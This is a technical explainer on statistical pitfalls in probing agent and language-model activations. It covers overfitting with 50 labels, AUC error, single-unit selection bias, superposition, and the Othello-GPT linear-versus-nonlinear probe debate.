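Here h is the list of the agent's hidden activations. The matrix W₁ and the constants b₁ turn h into one weighted sum for each of the probe's hidden nodes. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which allows the probe to be nonlinear. The weights w₂ and the constant b₂ combine the results into one number z, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability p that the human is satisfied. A linear probe leaves out the hidden nodes and computes p = sigmoid(w · h + b).

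Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For n labelled states, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the probe gives a 0.9 probability of satisfaction, that state adds 0.11 to the sum when the human is satisfied and 2.30 when the human is unsatisfied. Confident mistakes therefore have the largest effect on the weights.

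If the agent's layer has 128 units, as in the landmark task, and the probe has 16 hidden nodes, W₁ contains 128 × 16 = 2,048 weights. The 16 constants in b₁, the 16 weights in w₂ and the constant b₂ bring the total to 2,081 parameters (adjustable numbers), or about 42 for each of 50 labels. The main probes of Bush and colleagues had 160 parameters and learned from 3,000 episodes, so they were unlikely to overfit, that is, to learn accidental details of the training examples.

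A probe with 2,081 parameters can easily memorise 50 labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50 states and 128 units, that is 228 weights. They also trained large image classifiers on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted the training labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new photographs.

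Even a linear probe, with only 129 parameters, can fit any labelling of 50 states. To see why, replace each "yes" with +1 and each "no" with −1, and look for weights that give exactly those values:

w · hᵢ + b = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 50

This is a system of 50 linear equations with 129 unknowns. If the 50 activation vectors, each with an extra 1 added for the constant b, are linearly independent, the system has a solution for every choice of the labels tᵢ. Points in general position, meaning without any special alignment, satisfy this condition. The linear probe can then fit all of the about 10¹⁵ ways to label 50 states.

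Real activations might not meet the condition, for example if many units were always zero. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that linear probes in a layer with far more than 100 units could perfectly separate their 100 training images for all 148 objects. The same probes averaged only 81% on new images. So a perfect fit to the training labels is not evidence that the agent represents satisfaction. That evidence has to come from states the probe was not trained on.

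A probe trained on 50 labels can also succeed despite its parameter count. Many settings of the weights fit the labels, and the result depends on which one training finds. Zhang and colleagues note that for linear models, gradient descent finds a solution with small weights. Such a solution relies mostly on directions in which the activations vary a lot. In Wichers's agents, satisfaction seems to account for a good share of that variation, which may be why 50 labels were enough.

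### Limiting overfitting

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without it, once a linear probe separates the training labels, scaling up all its weights always reduces the loss further, so training has no natural end point. The penalty also tends to keep weights small on units that hardly vary. Because its effect depends on the scale of the units, the researcher should first rescale each unit to have the same spread, which requires no labels.

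The effect of weight decay may be modest. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it raised an image classifier's test accuracy from 85.8% to 86.0%, and the network fitted its training set perfectly with or without it. They concluded that such methods can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data. Their training sets were much larger than 50 examples, so the effect on a small probe could differ.

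A smaller hidden layer limits the probe more directly. With four hidden nodes instead of 16, the probe has 521 parameters, which is still ten times the number of labels. If the researcher first reduces the 128 units to ten values by principal component analysis, a probe with four hidden nodes has 49 parameters. The researcher can fit this reduction on unlabelled states, which take no human effort to collect. Wichers's probes scored almost as well after such a reduction, so a smaller probe may perform almost as well too.

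Tucker and colleagues added dropout, which sets randomly chosen probe inputs to zero at each training step. If two units carry the same information, a probe trained without dropout may rely on only one of them, while dropout pushes it to use both. They used it to make changes to the activations more effective, so their results don't show whether it helps a probe learn from few labels. A method that improves the test score also doesn't necessarily improve selectivity.

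Early stopping ends training when the loss on a separate set of labelled states stops improving. Anand and colleagues had 5,000 validation frames for this, alongside 35,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Someone with 50 labels might set aside ten, but an AUC measured on five satisfied and five unsatisfied states is typically off by about 0.09, which is too imprecise to show when to stop. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The researcher splits them into five groups, trains on four and checks on the fifth, and repeats this so that each group is used once for checking. The researcher then trains a final probe on all 50 labels for the number of steps that scored best on average.

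Wichers used early stopping for every method but doesn't specify which states were used to decide when to stop. If they were the same 500 states used for the final scores, those scores are somewhat too high and the method used far more than 50 labels.

Luck also affects the choice of settings. Wichers's average over four splits, with 100 evaluation states in each, could be off by about 0.013 even if the splits shared no states. If a search tries 20 equally good candidates with independent errors, the best will appear about 0.025 better than it is. Testing the winner on new states removes this bias. Wichers's ten final rounds did this in principle, provided their states were not part of the search.

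### Counting all the labels

Wichers's search for settings needed 150 labels if its four splits rearranged the same states, and 600 if each split used new ones. The ten final rounds needed between 550 and 5,500, again depending on whether they reused states. The simulation generated all of these labels automatically.

A careful experiment with labels from real people might use 50 labels for training, 100 for choosing settings and 500 for the final test. At five seconds per label, collecting all 650 would take under an hour. If an expert needed ten minutes per label, it would take about 108 hours, including about eight for the training labels.

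The 500 test labels only measure the probe's performance, so someone who trusted the method could use fewer. The 100 labels for choosing settings are harder to avoid. A fair comparison should therefore let each method divide all 150 remaining labels between training and choosing settings. The observation baseline, for example, could train on 120 and use 30 to choose its settings, and it might gain more from the extra training data than the probe would.

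### Sampling error and the luck of the labels

An AUC measured on a limited number of test states differs from the value that unlimited testing would give. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, provided a quick way to estimate the typical size of this difference, the standard error. Clinical studies such as *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* use their formula to check whether a sample is large enough. For an AUC of A, with n₁ satisfied and n₀ unsatisfied test states, it is

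SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random satisfied states both score higher than one unsatisfied state, and Q₂ the chance that one satisfied state scores higher than two unsatisfied ones.

For Wichers's best result, A is 0.93. If the 500 validation states were evenly divided, n₁ and n₀ are both 250, Q₁ is 0.869 and Q₂ is 0.896. The top of the fraction comes to 8.94 and the bottom to 62,500, so the standard error is about 0.012. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 0.91 to 0.95. The error depends on the number of test states and on the AUC itself:

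| Test states, half of each label | Error at AUC 0.93 | Error at AUC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The formula assumes that the test states are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review of medical studies, warns that the formula may understate the error when several lesions come from one patient, and frames from one episode raise the same problem. If 500 test states came from 50 episodes and the states within each episode were nearly identical, the true error would be closer to 0.038 than to 0.012. A researcher can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole episodes with replacement and measuring how much the AUC varies across the resamples.

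Detecting a small difference between two predictors takes many more states. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on an AUC of 0.80. An improvement of 0.10 takes 36 to 142 cases of each label, but an improvement of 0.02 takes 909 to 3,709. The lower figures apply when the two predictors' scores are strongly correlated across the same cases, so the probe and the observation baseline should be tested on the same states. A single round with 500 states is too small to confirm a gap of 0.02, the gap in the 2021 gridworld.

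None of these errors accounts for chance variation in which 50 states received labels. A set with several similar-looking angry humans would probably produce a worse probe than a set with angry humans in many different situations. Using more test states measures each probe more precisely but does not reduce this variation.

Suppose the true AUC of a probe trained on 50 labels has a standard deviation of 0.03 across label sets. With a sampling error of 0.012 included, the standard deviation is about 0.032 for the score from a single round and about 0.010 for the average of ten independent rounds. The average is a good estimate of how the method performs in general, but someone who can collect only one set of 50 labels gets one probe, and the standard deviation of its true AUC is still 0.03.

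A researcher can measure this variation by training probes on many different sets of 50 labels, testing them all on the same large set of states and reporting the spread of their scores. Wichers published only averages, so the risk of relying on a single set of 50 labels is unknown.

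## What the score of a single unit shows

A single-unit readout has no weights to fit, which makes it attractive when labels are scarce. The researcher computes an AUC for every unit on the labelled states, using the unit's value as the score, and keeps the unit with the highest AUC. The researcher then measures that unit's AUC again on states that were not used to choose it.

Some units' activations fall when the human is satisfied. Such a unit might have an AUC of 0.1, which becomes 0.9 if its sign is reversed. Wichers picked the unit with the highest AUC and doesn't mention reversing signs, so the search may have missed such units.

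### Advantages of using one unit

Even a linear probe can memorise 50 labels, but a single-unit readout usually can't, because it uses the labels only to choose the unit and perhaps a sign. It is also easy to inspect: the researcher can plot the unit's value over an episode or look at the states where it is highest and lowest, and may notice that it follows the number of apples rather than the human's mood.

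The researcher can also try every unit, so the search is complete. Finding the best set of several units is much harder. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, note that this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore rank units by approximate methods and train a classifier on the top few, which can make it hard to tell whether a result reflects the quality of the ranking or of the classifier. In some of Antverg and Belinkov's tests, a good classifier given a deliberately reversed ranking beat a weaker one given its own best ranking. A single-unit readout avoids this problem because it uses no classifier.

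A reliable unit in a ReLU layer can have a mediocre AUC because many states tie at zero. Suppose a unit is above zero in 60% of satisfied states and at zero in all other states. Its activation is positive only in satisfied states, but its AUC is only 0.8 because the other 40% of satisfied states tie with the unsatisfied ones.

### How well a useless unit can score

A layer has many units, and one of them may fit 50 labels by luck. If a unit's value has nothing to do with satisfaction, every ordering of the labelled states is equally likely. With n₁ satisfied and n₀ unsatisfied states, its AUC then averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

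√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀))

For 25 states of each kind, this is √(51 / 7,500), or about 0.082. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the same figure at an AUC of 0.5.

One useless unit would rarely score above 0.66. But the best of 512 useless units would score about 0.75 on the selection data, because the highest of 512 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher also allowed sign reversals, the best score would be about 0.77. On fresh states, the selected unit would fall back to 0.5.

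The figure of 512 is an illustration, because Wichers doesn't give the width of the agent's last hidden layer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes a standard Atari network with 512 units in that layer, while the earlier network of Mnih and colleagues had 256. The width matters less than the number of labels, as these expected scores for the best useless unit show:

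| Independent units | 50 labels | 150 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Real units are correlated, so 512 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky fit than 512 independent ones, and the true figures are probably somewhat lower. A researcher can estimate them directly by repeatedly shuffling the labels at random, rerunning the search and recording the best AUC.

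Selecting the highest-scoring unit is more likely to miss a weakly informative unit than a strongly informative one. On 50 labels, the score of a unit with a true AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.05, so that unit would nearly always outscore the best of 512 useless units. A unit with a true AUC of 0.70 would score below the best useless unit in roughly three searches out of four, and the researcher would then select a predictor no better than guessing. A poor score for the selected unit on fresh states is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no informative unit.

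### The claim that one neuron holds most of the information

Wichers reports a score of 0.88 for the best single unit, which is too high to be luck. Even if he had chosen the unit on the same 500 validation states he used to score it, the best of 512 useless units would have reached only about 0.58. Another result suggests that he scored the units on states he hadn't used to choose them. The best single value from the reduced images scored exactly 0.50, as expected of a useless value on new data, whereas choosing it on the validation states would probably have raised its score slightly.

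Wichers concludes that the agent's network represents most of the information about human preferences in a single unit. The best unit's AUC is 0.38 above chance, which is 88% of the network probe's margin of 0.43. The result implies that, in these agents, a researcher could rank states fairly well using only that unit's activation.

The 88% is not a share of the information, though, because AUC doesn't add up across units. The single unit misorders 12% of pairs and the network probe 7%, so the probe removes about two-fifths of the unit's errors. Another measure is d, the distance between the average scores of satisfied and unsatisfied states, in standard deviations. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The single unit then has a d of 1.66 and the probe 2.09. Evidence from independent units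 adds up in d², and the single unit's d² is 63% of the probe's.

The comparison also depends on how much the probe could learn from 50 labels. More labels might have raised its AUC well above 0.93, which would shrink the single unit's share. The activations contain at least as much information as the probe found, and possibly much more.

A high-scoring unit may not be the only one that carries the information. Several other units might score almost as well, and a probe might still reach 0.93 with the best unit removed. Wichers doesn't report that test. In the no-penalty agents, the probe scored 0.29 above chance and the best unit scored 0.23 above chance, or 79% as much. Knowing the human's mood didn't help those agents earn reward, so most of the concentration in one unit seems to occur even without the reward's influence.

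Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found substitutes of this kind when they re-tested "hallucination neurons" in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. These neurons are a small set of units in a language model whose values predict whether its answers will be wrong. Their linear probe had a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, and it kept between four and ten of the 348,160 units in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the set of questions. Those units predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, about 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on web searches.

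The units that Cavus and colleagues' probe selected predicted errors, but other units could have taken their place. Of the 22 selected units they checked, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with some unit that the probe had discarded. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared on average only 45 to 69% of the units that appeared in either. A penalty that spreads weight across correlated units gave a very different ranking, with at most a quarter of the selected units near the top. Someone who reports a best unit for satisfaction could run the same check by repeating the search with different sets of 50 labels and counting how often the same unit scores highest.

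### Why the choice of coordinates matters

A unit is one coordinate of the hidden activations, and the same agent could use different coordinates. A DQN computes each Q-value from its hidden activations h as wh + b. If someone multiplies h by an invertible matrix M and replaces w with wM⁻¹, the Q-values don't change, because (wM⁻¹)(Mh) = wh. The agent behaves as before, but each unit is now a mixture of the old ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why single coordinates in some layers have no special meaning.

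Rotating the activations can hide a good unit. If one unit has an AUC of 0.88 and another with the same spread contains only noise, and both are normally distributed, a 45-degree rotation produces two units that each score about 0.80. If a rotation spread the signal evenly across 256 units, each would score about 0.53, and a search with 50 labels would have almost no chance of finding any of them. A linear probe could still reach 0.88 with enough labels, because its weights can undo the rotation.

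A ReLU layer removes most of this freedom. If two units have values of −1 and −3 before ReLU, ReLU turns both into 0, and no matrix applied afterwards can change those zeros. Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and −2.83, which ReLU turns into 1.41 and 0. The later weights therefore can't compensate for a rotation before ReLU. Rotating after ReLU is still possible, as in the argument with M, but it adds a step that the original network doesn't have.

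*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that an invertible linear change before a ReLU can be undone by another after it exactly when the first change only reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. Neither operation affects the AUC of a single-unit readout, because reordering changes only the best unit's index and positive rescaling keeps the states in the same order.

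Godfrey and colleagues also counted how many units in an image classifier matched a recognisable visual concept, then counted again as they gradually rotated the coordinates. In the standard network, which applies ReLU at that point, the number of matching units fell as the rotation increased. In a version without that ReLU, the number started much lower but didn't fall. So ReLU seems to make a layer's own axes more likely than rotated ones to match recognisable concepts. Wichers doesn't specify the activation function, but both of the Atari networks above use ReLU, so his agents may have used it too.

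The axes are specific to one trained network, however. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with the same design but different random starting weights. Reordering and rescaling the units at the join preserved much of the accuracy, but a general linear map preserved noticeably more. Units in two such networks therefore don't match one to one, and an agent retrained from scratch may have no exact counterpart of the original best unit. Wichers reduced this problem by averaging over four agents, and the average of 0.88 suggests that most of them had some good unit.

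### More features than units

Even in a ReLU layer, a unit may respond to several unrelated features, or properties of the input, such as the human's mood and the colour of the stripes. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The directions that represent the features must then overlap, so reading one feature picks up traces of others.

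Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network that had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a unit that lines up with one feature also responds to two others at 0.31 times full strength and to the remaining two at −0.81 times. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together.

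A unit that responds to several features does not prove superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a network with no more features than units can still store them along rotated axes, so every unit responds to a mix of them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder from a specified class must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

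Because of superposition, a satisfaction probe's score depends heavily on which states are labelled. Suppose a unit rises both when the human is content and when a rarely used button appears at the edge of the screen. If the button is absent from nearly all the labelled states, the unit will score well but fail in later situations where the button is common. In the toy networks, features that were both important and common got their own dimensions, so this problem is probably less likely for such features. Satisfaction may well be one of them in the gridworld, where it affects the reward and there isn't much else to represent. A good single unit would be more surprising in a richer environment, where many more features would have to share the same units.

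A unit's score also depends on how the feature is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a network trained on Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were at most 75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were 99% accurate. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about how a network represents a feature are well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. By the same reasoning, a low single-unit score for "the human is angry now" doesn't rule out a high score for "the human will be angry soon".

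### A small set of reward-related units in language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for individual units that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, mostly in mathematics. The label is the model's success rather than a person's satisfaction, but the method is similar.

Xu and colleagues used temporal-difference learning to train a two-layer network probe on the hidden activations. At each step of the model's answer, they trained the probe's prediction towards its prediction at the next step. They trained the final prediction towards the actual reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then ranked the units by the total size of the probe's weights on each and removed the lowest-ranked units from the probe's input. The AUC hardly fell, even when less than 1% of the units remained.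 They call the remaining units "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to expected reward.

The AUC was modest when the probe predicted success before the model began its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the units and 0.62 for question length alone. The 0.67 uses the best pruning level for each case, so it may include its own selection effect unless the level was chosen using separate data. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

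Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of these units to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next word, or by Wanda, a method for finding parts of a network that matter to its output. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

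| Layer | Value units zeroed | Random units | Next-word units | Wanda units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

These are large effects for so few units, and random damage doesn't explain them. Showing that the units represent expected reward specifically is harder. Zeroing those in layer 2 cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the units are specific to reward, but general damage to the model could also produce this pattern, because a mathematical answer usually requires many more steps than recalling a fact and so gives more chances for an error.

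Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. They have not shown whether probes trained on different sets of the model's answers would select the same units. The selected units may also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values, and zeroing those could disrupt the model whatever they represent. In layer 2, they zeroed units chosen by four existing methods for finding unusual or influential coordinates, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value units. This makes it less likely that such an overlap explains the effect in layer 2, but layer 5, where the effect was largest, lacks these controls. The method also needs a clear reward signal, and they did not test it on open-ended writing or on models with more than 32 billion parameters.

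The units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No ReLU acts on that total directly, so in theory its axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the axes are special in practice and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate. If they are right, a signal may be concentrated in a few of these units partly because of the training algorithm, and not only because of what the model needs to represent.

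## When a nonlinear probe finds what a single unit misses

Unlike a single-unit readout, a network probe combines many units and can respond to them nonlinearly. A linear probe also combines many units, but only linearly. When a network probe beats the best unit, as Wichers's did by 0.93 to 0.88, the gap alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from combining units or from nonlinearity.

### Four cases with numbers

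Four invented cases separate the two. Each assumes that the probe has enough labels to find the best weights.

Suppose first that each of four units has an average activation one standard deviation higher in satisfied states than in unsatisfied ones, with independent, normally distributed noise. Each unit then has an AUC of Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. Adding the four units multiplies the difference between the averages by four but the standard deviation of the noise only by two. The sum therefore separates the two groups by two standard deviations, and its AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. A linear probe can compute this sum by giving the units equal weights. Much of the gain depends on the noise being independent. If the noise in each pair of units had a correlation of 0.5, the sum's AUC would be only 0.81.

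In another case, the label compares two quantities. Humans differ in how many apples they will tolerate losing, and each is satisfied as long as the agent has taken fewer than that. One unit holds the number of apples taken and another holds the tolerance, both on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A human with tolerance t is satisfied with probability t, so tolerance has a density of 2t among satisfied humans and 2(1 − t) among unsatisfied ones. The AUC of the tolerance unit is

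∫₀¹ 2t(2t − t²) dt = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The apple unit scores the same as the tolerance unit once its sign is reversed. Neither unit is reliable alone, because a tolerant human may have lost many apples. A linear probe that subtracts the apple unit from the tolerance unit scores 1.0.

Subtraction can even make use of a unit with an AUC of 0.5. If one unit encodes satisfaction plus image brightness and another encodes only brightness, subtracting the second from the first leaves satisfaction. A search that ranks units by their individual AUCs would discard the brightness unit.

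The label can also correspond to a middle range of one unit's values. For example, a unit might track how much the human threatens the apples, with values near 0 when the fence has frightened the human away, near 1 when the human is angry, and in between when the human is content. If its values are spread evenly and the human is satisfied between 0.25 and 0.75, every satisfied state has a higher value than the frightened ones and a lower value than the angry ones, so the AUC is 0.5. *Arrow plot*, a paper on finding genes that behave differently in two groups of patients, points out that AUC assumes high values go with the positive group, which isn't true of this unit. A linear probe on the unit can only keep its order or reverse it, so it also scores 0.5. The function −|u − 0.5|, where u is the unit's value, scores 1.0, and a network probe can compute it with two ReLU nodes because |x| =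 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A unit can score well and still have this arrangement. If the satisfied range ran from 0.4 to 0.9 instead, the unit would have an AUC of 0.8, and a researcher might think it was noisy even though it determines the label exactly.

Whether the middle range needs a nonlinear probe also depends on the other units in the layer, because one of them may already compute the nonlinear step. If the agent has another unit equal to ReLU(u − 0.5), the weighted sum u − 2·ReLU(u − 0.5) rises until u reaches 0.5 and then falls, so a linear probe scores 1.0.

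The last case is an exclusive-or, a rule that depends on whether two yes-or-no features match. Let unit a be +1 if the agent offers the human an apple and −1 if it doesn't, and let unit b be +1 if the human wants one and −1 if not. The human is satisfied when a and b are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit has an AUC of 0.5, because the human is satisfied half the time whether that unit is +1 or −1.

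No linear probe does better, because flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the label unchanged but negates the score w₁a + w₂b. The scores of satisfied states are therefore symmetric around zero, as are those of unsatisfied states, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. But a network probe with two ReLU nodes can compute |a + b|, which is 2 when the features match and 0 when they don't, so it reaches an AUC of 1.0.

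| What the label depends on | Best unit | Linear probe | Network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four faint, independent signals | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A comparison of two quantities | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A middle range of one unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Whether two features match | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Only the middle range and the match require a nonlinear probe.

A linear probe can score well on an exclusive-or in real data, because the four combinations are rarely equally common. Suppose the human wants an apple in 80% of states and the agent offers one in 80%, independently. The human wanted an apple and was offered one in about 94% of the satisfied states, and the sum a + b has an AUC of 0.94. Yet this linear probe gives its lowest score to every satisfied human who wanted nothing and was offered nothing.

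### The gap between 0.88 and 0.93

The rise in AUC from 0.88 for Wichers's best single unit to 0.93 for the network probe is no evidence that the agent represents satisfaction nonlinearly, because a weighted sum of units could do as well. If the units' noise were independent, summing two units with an AUC of 0.88 each would give about 0.95. Adding one unit with an AUC of 0.81 to the best unit, with suitable weights, would give 0.93, and so would adding ten units with an AUC of 0.61 each.

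A more specific explanation is that the agent may well represent anger and fright in different units, although the label is "no" for both. A unit that detected anger perfectly but did not respond to fright would rank every satisfied state above every angry one, but would give satisfied and frightened states the same score. If 76% of the unsatisfied states involved anger, its AUC would be 0.88. A linear probe could then improve on it by adding a unit that responds to fright. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to test by scoring each unit separately on angry and frightened states.

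Units whose activation falls when the human is satisfied could also explain part of the gap. A network probe can use these units, but Wichers's search may have missed them.

The AUC jumps more for the Q-values, from 0.63 for the best single Q-value to 0.79 for a network trained on all three. Adding three normally distributed scores with an AUC of 0.63 and independent noise would reach only 0.72, so independent noise can't explain the jump. The three Q-values probably share most of their noise. They all fall when few steps remain, and subtracting one from another removes that shared part. The difference shows how much better one action is than another, which depends on whether the human is about to take apples. Subtraction is linear, so even this jump doesn't require a nonlinear probe.

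Wichers's table has no linear probe on the activations, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the nonlinearity. If a linear probe had scored about 0.93 with the same 50 labels and the same search for settings, combining units would explain the whole gap. A score near 0.88 would have suggested that the nonlinearity mattered.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute about linear and nonlinear probes concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which makes the trapped discs change colour.

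Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT, the type of network behind many language models, to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the squares played so far. They did not give this network, Othello-GPT, the rules, the disc colours or a picture of the board. It was not trained with rewards, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, but probing it raises the same problem.

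After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on normal games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the error rates, with the range across the network's eight layers:

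| Network probed | Linear probe | Network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes never got below 20% error, and they did barely better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% on the trained network. On the random network, their error rates were only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points lower than those of linear probes, so the nonlinear probes were evidently not working out the board from the list of moves by themselves.

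Li and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the predictions would change accordingly. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the network probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise recover the original colour from earlier information. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

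Judged against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change to the activations and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board affected its moves and appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### The same board with different labels

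The first conclusion held up, but the second did not. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels. The new labels were "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs, whatever their colour.

In the Othello experiment in the survey by Lee and colleagues, linear probes reached 75.0% accuracy when the labels were black and white, and network probes reached 98.7%. With the new, better labels, linear probes reached 99.6%, so they were more accurate than the more flexible network probes that used the old labels.

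This happens because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t match. A linear probe can read m, and presumably t as well, but no weighted sum of the two gives the colour.

The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, and they are easy to detect because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76.5% of the time. In the two studies, the best linear probes for colour were 75% and 80% accurate.

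The network probes seem to have found m and t in the activations and combined them. The comparison with random weights could not show this, because a network with random weights has not learned which discs belong to whom, so a probe on it has no m to combine with t.

The labels "mine" and "yours" also make sense for the task. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that represents discs relative to the player about to move can use one method to find legal moves for both. A person looking at the board would naturally label the discs black and white, but the network doesn't need those labels to find legal moves.

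Linear probes also made the interventions simpler. Instead of running gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 with gradient descent. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for gradient descent.

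In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello games and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

### What a gap between linear and nonlinear probes means

Researchers often take a gap between the two kinds of probe as a sign of a nonlinear representation. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) adopt this reading in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They probed a language model for relations such as "above" and "left of" in sentences like "The cup is above the table". Their linear probes were nearly perfect and matched the nonlinear ones, so they concluded that the representation was linear. That inference is sound, because a linear probe that works shows that a linear readout exists. Inferring a nonlinear representation from a gap is weaker. Othello-GPT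 produced a very large gap because of the researchers' choice of labels.

Nanda and colleagues use an example from physics to show that whether a representation counts as linear depends on how the feature is described. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects, so a network that calculates it might have a unit equal to the squared distance. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and both descriptions fit the network equally well. The choice doesn't affect the AUC of a single-unit readout, because squaring positive numbers keeps them in the same order.

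Researchers probing for satisfaction should try other labels before concluding that an agent's representation is nonlinear. In the apple example, an agent might directly represent whether the human is getting what it wants. A linear probe for satisfaction would then work perfectly, while one for "the human wants an apple" might fail. If the agent instead represented wants and offers separately, the results would be reversed. In the gridworld, the obvious alternative labels are "angry", "frightened" and "about to take apples".

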